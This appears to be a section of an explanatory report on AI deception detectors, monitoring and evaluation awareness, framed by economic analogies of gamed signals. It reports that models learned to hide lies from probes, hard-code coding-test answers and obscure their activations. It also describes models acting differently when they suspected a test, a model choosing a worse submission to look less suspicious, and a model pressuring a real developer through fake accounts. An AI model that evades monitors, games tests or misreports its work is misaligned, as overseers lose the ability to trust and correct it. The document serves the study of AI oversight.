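We can't tell from these cases how often gaming corrupts a signal, because successful manipulation is rarely observed. Jacob and Levitt tested their method for detecting cheating by teachers by altering real answer sheets on a computer. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught 4% of cases. When they corrected six for half the class, it caught fewer than 60%, and only 34% if the altered answers were scattered. It wrongly flagged simulated good teachers who raised scores by a similar amount 2% of the time. Their estimate that cheating occurs in 4 to 5% of classrooms is therefore probably too low, and the cheats they found were probably clumsier than those they missed.

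The detection method also affects what kind of manipulation researchers find. Before automation, studies of Chinese pollution data looked for suspicious patterns around an index value of 100, an important official threshold. As Greenstone and colleagues note, such patterns can't show whether officials also changed readings far from the threshold. But researchers tend to look where they already suspect manipulation, so published cases may make corrupted signals seem more common than they are.

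The Brazilian study largely avoids the problem of detecting students who gamed the exam. If some students cheated without being caught, their scores still counted in the correlation with college outcomes, and the correlation rose anyway. A principal that can eventually observe the outcome it cares about can use the same method.

Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors measure air quality only once every six days, on a schedule known in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air in these areas was significantly worse on the days in between. Polluters seem to have cut back temporarily on monitored days, especially when a city was at risk of breaking the rules. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments were involved. The readings were accurate but gave a misleading picture of overall air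 quality, so checking the equipment would not have revealed the problem.

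## Experiments that train language models against deception detectors

Unlike a lender or school, an AI developer can examine its agent's internal computations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can record these numbers while the model gives answers they know to be truthful or deceptive, then find the weighted sum that best separates the two. This formula, called a *deception detector* or *probe*, is then applied to the activations behind a new answer to estimate whether that answer is deceptive. Here the developer is the principal, the model is the agent, the model's honesty is its type, and the detector's output is the signal.

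The experiments below often measure a detector by its *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher reading than a randomly chosen truthful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Detectors can score above 0.99 on models with no incentive to lower the reading.

A developer can use a detector only to inspect a finished model, or can use its readings in training as well. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers to a question, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. If a high reading reduces the reward, training favours answers with low readings, which include both honest answers and deceptive ones that the detector misses. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged for answers its misalignment monitors flag, because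 penalising them might teach models to hide misbehaviour.

### Paying for undetected lies

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) set up a case in which lying is rewarded unless the detector catches it. They used about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, a company's chief financial officer asks the company's chatbot whether anything unusual has happened recently. The chatbot's instructions mention that the company's app recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that anything happened.

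Cundy and Gleave assumed that ordinary reviewers can't recognise such lies and prefer them to the truth, while expert reviewers can recognise them but cost more. They built a detector from a small part of the data that experts had labelled, and sent every answer it flagged to the experts. They valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1, and a detected lie at −1. The reviewers were simulated and preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time.

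The researchers then trained Llama models, small language models from Meta, on these preferences using two methods. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a second model, trained to predict the reviewers' preferences, scores them. In DPO, the model learns only from the fixed pairs of answers. In some GRPO runs, mainly those where the detector caught less than about 70% of the lies in the data, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. With DPO, deception stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter model lied in 22% of its answers.

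### Why the break-even rate misleads

If the detector catches a fixed share t of a model's lies, a lie earns 2 with probability 1 − t and −1 with probability t, which averages 2 − 3t. The truth earns 1, so lying earns more on average only if t is below one third. The table compares this calculation with three of the trained models.

| Share of lies in the data that the detector caught | Average reward for a lie at that rate | Training method | Deceptive answers after training |
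|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.29 | GRPO | 93% |
| 82% | −0.46 | DPO | 15% |
| 95% | −0.85 | GRPO | 8% |

Lying should not have benefited the model in any of these cases. The model in the first row lied almost every time because its lies no longer resembled those in the data, and almost all of them scored below the detector's cutoff. The 57% applied to lies that nobody had adapted to the detector, much as a credit score's accuracy on old records applies to borrowers who had no score to influence.

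Many of this model's lies still had much higher readings than truthful answers did. Like the loan applicants who raised their scores only as far as the cutoff, the model had lowered its readings only enough to fall below the detector's cutoff. The developer could have caught more of the lies by lowering the cutoff, though this would also have caused more false alarms.

The one-third rule does work for random checks, because a model can't change its chance of being picked. Suppose half of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of truthful answers. It sends 48,600 answers to the experts. If the experts instead reviewed 48,600 answers chosen at random, they would catch about 40% of the lies, which is enough to make lying unprofitable.

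If only 5% of the answers were lies, the detector would send the experts about 5,900 answers. Reviewing the same number at random would catch only 5% of the lies, and lying would be well rewarded. A detector is therefore most useful when lies are rare, but building one then takes more expert reviews. By Cundy and Gleave's formula, the experts would have to review about 60,000 answers to find the 3,000 lies used to train it.

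### What favoured honesty

Cundy and Gleave found that a more accurate detector, less exploration during training, and a stronger penalty for departing from the original model all made honesty more likely.

When the detector caught more than 90% of the lies in the data, GRPO produced mostly honest models at all three sizes tested. An undetected lie still earned a reward of 2, so the incentive alone doesn't explain this. A likely reason is that the scoring model had seen too few undetected lies to learn what distinguished them. When the researchers trained the scoring model on the true rewards, the language models needed a more accurate detector to become honest. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which would weaken this protection. But detectors also improve with model size, from an AUROC of 0.981 on the smallest Llama model to 0.995 on one with 70 billion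 parameters, and nobody knows which effect will matter more.

Exploration matters because a model has to encounter a rewarded lie in training before it can learn to repeat it. With GRPO, the model generates eight answers to each question and learns from which ones receive the highest reward. With DPO, it sees one truthful and one deceptive answer, both written by someone else. DPO models lied gradually more as the detector missed more lies, which suggests that they learned how often reviewers preferred lies but not which lies would escape detection. The drawback of DPO is that methods that let models explore generally produce better models.

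Training commonly includes a penalty that grows as the new model's answers become less likely under the original model. When the detector caught about 70% of the lies in the data, GRPO models with a weak penalty gave undetected deceptive answers about 90% of the time, but deception fell towards zero with a strong penalty. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of the lies, and hardly at all with DPO. It favours honesty only if the original model is honest. Cundy and Gleave doubt that leading developers could use such a strong penalty, because those developers have been weakening it when they train reasoning models.

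False alarms can undo some of the benefit of a sensitive detector. In a cheaper version of the scheme without expert review, every flagged answer lost its reward. Most answers were honest when the detector caught 80 to 90% of lies, but deception increased again above 90%, where the detector also flagged many truthful answers. These results are preliminary, and one unusually deceptive model accounts for part of the increase.

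All these experiments used one set of questions and small models, and none measured whether honest answers were also helpful. The three factors are likely to matter elsewhere, but the detection rate at which models turn deceptive will probably differ.

### Cheating on coding tests

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that rewarded models for code that passed a visible test but did not directly reward lies. Some models learned to hard-code the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The researchers then penalised high readings from a deception detector. Some models stayed honest. Others continued to cheat, and either their activations changed so that the detector no longer responded or they changed their output in a way that lowered the reading.

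The activations changed with or without a penalty. The penalty itself encouraged only changes in output, and Taufeeque and colleagues show mathematically why this should happen with methods like GRPO. These methods include the detector's reading in the score for a finished answer and make high-scoring answers more likely. They don't work backwards through the detector to find activations that would lower the reading.

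*The Deception Problem* (2026), a newsletter from the study researchers' employer, FAR.AI, adds that models that learned to cheat came to represent this kind of cheating as honest. If so, a low reading from the detector may correctly describe how the model represents its answer and still mislead a principal who wants to know whether the code is honest.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that models could stay honest if both the detector penalty and the penalty for departing from the original model were strong enough. Hochberg's analysis of their published results supports this. It measures the gap between the share of solutions that passed the visible test and the share that passed all the tests, including hidden ones. Taufeeque and colleagues classified a model as deceptive if this gap exceeded 30 percentage points.

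| Strength of detector penalty | Training runs | Runs with a gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 72% |
| 1 | 86 | 53% |
| 3 | 90 | 34% |
| 10 | 90 | 14% |

Models trained with stronger penalties tended to cheat less, but a low reading was only weak evidence that a model didn't cheat. Of the 266 runs with a penalty, 34% had a gap above 30 points. Hochberg selected the 67 runs whose average reading was at most 0.1 both on the trained model's activations and on the original model's activations when it processed the same answers. Of these, 28% still had a gap above 30 points.

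The cutoff of 0.1 was part of the problem. For two of the three detectors, the models trained with the strongest penalty for departing from the original model all had small gaps but failed the screen because their readings were above the cutoff. A separate cutoff for each detector might have worked better, but choosing those cutoffs would require testing the code independently.

The kind of detector can also greatly affect how often a model cheats. In another coding experiment, *hacktrace* (2026) penalised solutions using a detector whose only input was the text of the finished files. Late in training, 46% of the solutions that passed the test were cheating, compared with 1.5% when the penalty came from the paper's own detector. The text detector's AUROC on these solutions was between 0.13 and 0.18, so it usually rated honest code as more suspicious than cheating code. Frankel and Kartik's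 model allows for this reversal, as in the example where high ratings became evidence of a bad product.

### Detectors that drift

Detectors can also fail when nobody trains against them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that Taufeeque and colleagues tested detectors on four models after training that never used the detectors. Outside the domain the detectors were built for, their average AUROC fell to 0.376, though the results varied widely. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) notes that detectors built for the coding task could still separate cheating from honest code when refitted to the trained models, but refitted detectors for general deception did much worse.

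Refitting a probe helps because training changes the model's activations, which can make the old probe less accurate. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested probes for information in the model's context while the model trained on a coding reward. The score of a probe fixed at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of one refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792, so refitting prevented about half of the loss.

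*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) restored the performance of drifted probes in all nine cases it tested by converting the newer model's activations back into the earlier version's form. The conversion required matching activations from both versions but no new labels. The paper concludes that probes used to monitor a model during training must be recalibrated.

Björkegren and Grissen's credit score based on phone use also lost accuracy before any customer had a reason to manipulate it. A developer therefore needs a comparison model that went through the same training without the penalty to measure how much of a detector's decline the penalty caused.

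### Failed readings without concealment

Jayabahu shows that the data used to build a truth detector can cause it to label true statements "false", which can make it seem that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In his experiment, a model receives a secret number, either 0 or 1, with instructions to tell an ally the number and a rival the opposite number.

A researcher might build a truth detector using only conversations with allies. In these, the true number always matches the answer the task calls for, so the data can't show which of the two the detector has learned to read. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. In conversations with rivals, the two are opposites, so a detector that reads the answer the task calls for will get the truth wrong every time, even if the activations still contain it.

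Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. A detector built from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival conversations, meaning it ranked examples almost entirely in the wrong order. A detector built from both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second detector was trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of aliasing. But it does show that activations can still contain information about the truth when a detector scores near zero.

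Testing the detector on more honest answers would not reveal the problem. Two detectors for another model both classified every held-out conversation with an ally correctly, but on the same conversations with a rival, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. A developer needs cases where the truth and the expected answer differ, which usually means labelled examples of deception. The developer may not have any for a model it has never caught lying.

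The instructions included the secret number, so the successful detector may just have found a copy of it. A real monitor often has to judge facts that nobody has stated. When Jayabahu made models work out the number for themselves, a detector could still read it perfectly in one model's later layers, but none of these models lied reliably. He does not claim that aliasing explains the failures Taufeeque and colleagues found. His result rules out one inference from a failed reading, but it doesn't show what caused any particular failure.

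Bottman and Oblomkov found a simpler problem with detectors after training models on logic puzzles. Some models learned to claim that a conclusion followed from the given facts when it did not. A detector built before this training still ranked true and false cases well in these models, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, but at its original cutoff it misclassified 55% to 98% of the cases where the conclusion did not follow. Its scores had shifted without losing much information, so a developer with some labelled cases could have corrected for the shift by choosing a new cutoff.

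### When training changes the type

Reinforcement learning can change what a model is able or inclined to do, as well as how it appears to the detector. The puzzle experiment shows how this can make a simple calculation of incentives unreliable. When a conclusion did not follow, the model could bluff by claiming that it did, which earned a guaranteed reward b. It could instead say that the conclusion did not follow and list everything that did, which earned r if a program accepted the list as correct. If the model's lists are correct with probability p, honesty earns a higher reward on average when pr is greater than b.

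Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven settings, including coding and school mathematics, and no run that started with pr above b ended in widespread bluffing. When pr started at 0.95 times b, where the rule predicts bluffing, all four models trained with the checking program first became less honest and then recovered, ending 68 to 85% honest. Their lists had become more accurate, which raised p from 0.77 to about 0.87 and pr to about 1.07 times b.

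In a control experiment, honest answers earned r at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate. The average reward was the same at first, but better lists earned nothing extra, and every model below the threshold ended up bluffing. The outcome therefore depended on both the initial stakes and whether honest work could become more rewarding before the model stopped attempting it.

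Detectors can also encourage this kind of improvement. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to correct or withdraw its own false claims. Detectors evaluated each attempt from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. This cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having a stronger language model check the claims on the web. The trained model and its checking system together produced 58% fewer false claims, but changes in how the model wrote without the system's help accounted for only 10 of those 58 percentage points.

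When the system did not insert corrections, the trained model made about as many claims per answer as before, so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less. The detectors also picked out good corrections about equally well from the trained model's own activations. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the detectors, though they accept that more training might change this. Similarly, the students in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model study if studying is the quickest way to raise their marks.

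*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) penalised models for activations that a detector associated with harmful answers. When the detector stayed fixed, the penalty fell to zero, but the models still complied with many harmful requests. Harmful answers became much rarer when the detector was updated after every training step.

The researchers also used updated detectors to train a model to be more honest. Its score on a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the detector. Detectors built after this training could still separate honest from dishonest answers, with an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99. The test had only 100 prompts, and the researchers used the same prompts to choose which version of each model to report, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. In the experiments on harmful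 requests, the detector penalised harmful answers but gave the model no example of a good one, and many of the new answers were garbled or off the subject.

The two studies' results probably differ because they used the detector's reading differently in training. Prasad and colleagues used it only to score finished text, and they took the activations from a model that did not change. The other study adjusted the model's activations directly to reduce the reading, so a fixed detector soon stopped matching them. Bottman and Oblomkov report supporting evidence from Fel and colleagues, who found that a detector built before training stayed largely reliable even when its readings affected the reward, provided that training did not backpropagate through the detector.

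### Training pressure as stakes

The penalty for departing from the original model resembles the cost of manipulation in Frankel and Kartik's model. Suppose a model's answers have an average honesty reading of η before training, with a variance of 1, and each extra point of the reading earns a reward of v. Training usually measures departure from the original model by the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If both sets of readings are normally distributed with a variance of 1, it equals half the squared difference between their averages. A model whose average reading is x then gains vx and pays k(x − η)²/2, where k is the strength of the penalty. The best average reading is

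x = η + v/k.

The borrowers' formula was x = η + mβγ. The reward v corresponds to β, the weight the principal puts on the signal, and 1/k corresponds to mγ, the stakes m times the agent's gaming ability γ. Halving the penalty k shifts the reading as much as doubling the stakes. If v is 1, the reading rises by 1 when k is 1 and by 10 when k is 0.1. This fits Cundy and Gleave's finding that weaker penalties led to more undetected lies when the detector was only moderately accurate.

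As with credit scores, the developer can correct for a shift in the detector's readings that is the same for all lies, but the readings become less reliable if some lies are easier to disguise than others.

A developer sets both v and k, whereas a lender can't choose how hard it is for borrowers to manipulate their scores. But the developer can't make k very large, because the penalty applies to every change in the model's answers, including real improvements in honesty.

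All of this can happen without the language model intending to deceive anyone or even knowing that there is a detector. In Hochberg's model of training, behaviours that earn more than the average reward become more common and the others become rarer. Suppose a completed task earns 1, minus 0.2 for the effort of honest work or 0.05 for the effort of cheating, and hiding the cheating subtracts another 0.05. A monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating. The table shows average payoffs before and after the developer starts withholding the reward for any cheating that the monitor catches.

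| Behaviour | Payoff before the penalty | Payoff with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a task the model can solve | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Giving up on a task it can't solve | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Hidden cheating | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Before the penalty is added, open cheating earns the most reward on every task. Afterwards, the model earns the most by working honestly on tasks it can solve and by hiding its cheating on tasks it can't. Hidden cheating would be worse than giving up only if the monitor caught more than 90% of it. The developer could instead repair the test so that no form of cheating earns a reward, or reward the model for correctly reporting that a task is impossible.

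The published coding runs do not test this model, because nobody measured the costs or how often the detector caught each kind of cheating. They also show less cheating at higher penalties, so a penalty can lead to concealment but does not always do so. The model still suggests that developers should be careful about early success, because if hidden cheating is very rare when the penalty begins, it takes a long time to spread, and the monitor will report a steady fall in cheating until then.

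## Observations of frontier AI models under inspection

Most of the models in those experiments were small, and the researchers had rewarded lying or cheating. Developers and government testers also inspect *frontier models*, the most capable models of the day, which nobody has deliberately trained to deceive. They examine a model's behavior in tests, its activations, and its *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a problem. They use these signals to try to predict what the model will do in ordinary use, which is harder if the model can tell it is being tested.

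### How often models suspect a test

An *alignment evaluation* tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has a chance to do otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs these tests on models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

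*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of earlier AISI tests. The model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, and the testers check whether it sabotages safety research. They also measure the model's ability to tell a test from real use and its tendency to do so unprompted. A model may recognize a test when asked but never consider the question while it works.

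Anthropic's automated audit uses a narrower measure than AISI's. It puts a model through many simulated situations. An investigator with tools for reading activations then reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the activations link the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. AISI's 96% includes cases where the model merely raised the possibility of a test, so it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 43%.

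Counts of how often models mention being tested can also change for unimportant reasons. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, commented on being in a test about 30% more often than its predecessor. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, attributes this mostly to more frequent and differently worded refusals, and less to a change in how the model reasoned about tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can also often tell when they are being tested, and that unrealistic data or tool responses can give a test away.

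Anthropic said in its assessment of Mythos 5.2 that the model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model may behave well in a test because it has good values or because it suspects it is being tested.

### What would show that suspicion changed behaviour

A model that recognises a test but acts as it would have anyway is not manipulating the tester, because its behaviour still gives an accurate signal. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude, which cheema quotes. Claude may say that it suspects a test, but should behave as if the consequences could be real.

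To show manipulation, a tester needs evidence that the model would have acted differently if it hadn't suspected a test, and that the difference made it look better. Test results alone can't provide this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it believes are tests and 10% of those it believes are real. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during testing and 5% of the time in ordinary use, it misbehaves 2.3% of the time during testing and 9.6% of the time in ordinary use. A model that misbehaved 2.3% of the time regardless of what it suspected would get the same test result.

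Comparing transcripts where the model suspected a test with those where it didn't doesn't help much either. In this example, only four of every 100 test runs are free of suspicion, and there is about a 66% chance that none of the four contains misbehaviour. The two groups also differ in other ways, since Mythos Preview showed clear awareness mainly in the most extreme scenarios, which might produce unusual behaviour even in a model that suspected nothing.

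A better method is to change how strongly the model suspects it is being tested while keeping the scenario fixed. Anthropic describes one such experiment in its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview. Researchers suppressed the patterns in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested, then repeated the behavioural tests. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, so awareness had apparently improved its results on those tests. Suppression had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Anthropic acknowledges having no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose hidden misalignment, and it didn't use the method in its most realistic tests. cheema mainly criticises the Mythos 5.2 assessment for offering little or no estimate of how awareness changed that model's behaviour.

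*ai safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25*, a research digest, describes a training method that substantially reduced scheming in reasoning models, though part of the improvement came from the models' awareness that they were being tested. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's findings, reports that models sometimes perform differently when monitored.

The Mythos Preview update also contains an example of a model altering a result to influence an evaluator. In a test of AI research ability, the model had several submissions that scored unfairly well, and it chose a worse-scoring one to look less suspicious. The transcript includes the model's reason for this choice. Anthropic reports only one such transcript, which shows that this can happen but not that it is common.

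Testers can also compare tests with real use, much as Zou compared air quality on monitored and unmonitored days. Anthropic relies mainly on records of its own staff's use of a model, which evaluation awareness can't distort because the work is real. The most worrying behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview appeared in this use, not in the company's tests. The tests may have missed it simply because they lacked such complex settings. Ordinary office work also rarely involves the extreme situations that testers worry about most.

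Another option is to make tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool that simulates the environments where companies use models. In its tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that awareness of the test had influenced them. Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage that was already under way.

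### When suspicion makes a model behave worse

Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

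In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for this belief. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results.

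Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against dismissing bad behaviour even if the model thought nobody could get hurt. The original incident supports them, since the model was wrong about its targets. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones could behave the same way in ordinary use. Bad behaviour is therefore still evidence of a problem when the model suspects it is being tested, though good behaviour in that situation is weaker evidence of safety.

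Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

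### Detectors without an answer key

A deception detector that reads a model's activations could in principle reveal whether the model is behaving well only for the test. But developers can't measure how well a detector works without examples of answers they know to be deceptive and answers they know to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such examples for *strategic deception*, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

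Strategy can be hard to tell from habit. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out and plays, may understand that it is misleading its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, habit is the more likely explanation. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not aim to make Alice believe anything. Researchers can investigate by changing the information the model has about the other person and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

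Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model is being dishonest. One prompt in MASK, a common honesty benchmark, casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility and has the President ask about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, gave a false answer but described its own posture and expression as if writing a story. This would count as dishonest under MASK, although the model may not have been trying to fool anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess the job of the person who wrote such prompts, it often answered that the person was an AI safety researcher, but it rarely gave that answer for prompts from real applications. Evaluation awareness can therefore make both the model's behaviour in tests and the labels on the test data unreliable.

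A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to stop saying so. They think Gemini had probably come to believe it, in which case its false statement was not a lie. With the MASK characters, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always worked.

Smith and colleagues treat a belief as something we attribute to a system because it helps us predict the system's behaviour. We can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, so we can often work out what it believes from what it does. But nobody knows what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In a conversation, its statements are also its only actions, so when two statements conflict, there may be no independent evidence of which one reflects its belief.

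Researchers could use the chain of thought to label answers as deceptive or honest, since a model sometimes writes that it intends to deceive. But these labels can make a worse detector score higher. Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers and writes out its intention in 60 of them. Researchers would then label the other 40 as honest. A detector that recognised only written intentions would get a perfect score while missing 40% of the deception. One that caught all 100 cases would appear to have raised 40 false alarms.

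Training a model to deceive doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the deception may be a habit, or the model may not hold the belief that researchers tried to give it. Such models are still useful for testing other forms of inspection. In four exercises, Anthropic's auditors examined deliberately misaligned models. They found the misalignment in the first three but missed it in the most recent, although the company's separate monitoring system detected that model's harmful behaviour.

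Despite these arguments, a detector built from simple lies might also work on strategic deception, but a developer would need evidence of this before taking a major step, such as withdrawing a model, based on the detector's reading. Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying models that act as agents, whose actions can contradict what they say. They also suggest measuring whether a model's behaviour changes as a test becomes more obvious. This wouldn't detect deception itself, but it requires no judgement about the model's beliefs and would help show whether test results can predict ordinary behaviour.

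### Signals kept out of training

A signal can also lose its value when the developer trains on it, as the experiments with deception detectors showed. Smith and colleagues warned in 2025 that rewards based on a model's chain of thought might teach the model to obscure its reasoning. Anthropic reports in its update on Mythos Preview that it doesn't train directly against its alignment audits, its monitors, or any monitoring based on activations or the chain of thought, with two exceptions involving the chain of thought. The company gives up an immediate use of the evidence to keep it informative, like a principal that commits to underusing a signal.

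Anthropic still acts on what its inspections find. When an audit or monitor reveals a problem, researchers build a separate, simple test that reproduces it and use that test to develop a remedy. The training data for the remedy come from a third source, and the original audit or monitor is not used in the process. For example, after early versions of Mythos Preview took excessive measures to complete tasks, Anthropic added training exercises that differed from its evaluations. These rewarded the model only for avoiding the bad behaviour, not for completing the task. Rewarding completion might have encouraged a hidden version of the same behaviour.

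A stress test of Anthropic's training monitor illustrates why it helps to keep the monitor's feedback from models. The monitor reliably caught a set of examples in which a model exploited flaws in its tasks. After one attempt to disguise them, it still caught every example often enough to treat it as a severe problem. After many attempts with feedback from the monitor, it caught about 40% of the examples less often than that. Anthropic considers the repeated attempts unrealistically hostile because its training doesn't give models this feedback.

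The policy makes some problems slower to fix. Anthropic took several months to develop a fix for models that resorted to blackmail in tests, and the fix used training data very different from those tests. It has deliberately left other problems unfixed, including unwanted whistleblowing, because it hasn't studied their causes well enough to address them in a principled way. In the meantime, users still encounter faults that direct training might have removed, or might only have kept from appearing in tests.

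The separation is also hard to maintain. The two exceptions were filters with access to the chain of thought, which had screened some training data taken from earlier models, and a technical error that gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, mainly office tasks and computer use. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to keep secrets. Pressure can also pass from one model to the next. Mythos Preview learned partly from transcripts of earlier models, and some of those models' predecessors had been under pressure to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

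Even a signal that nobody trains against can become less informative. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that this was unintentional. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) had drawn a similar conclusion in May from 25 expert interviews and a literature review, and recommended that developers track and report such changes. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in AISI's tests, some faster than expected.
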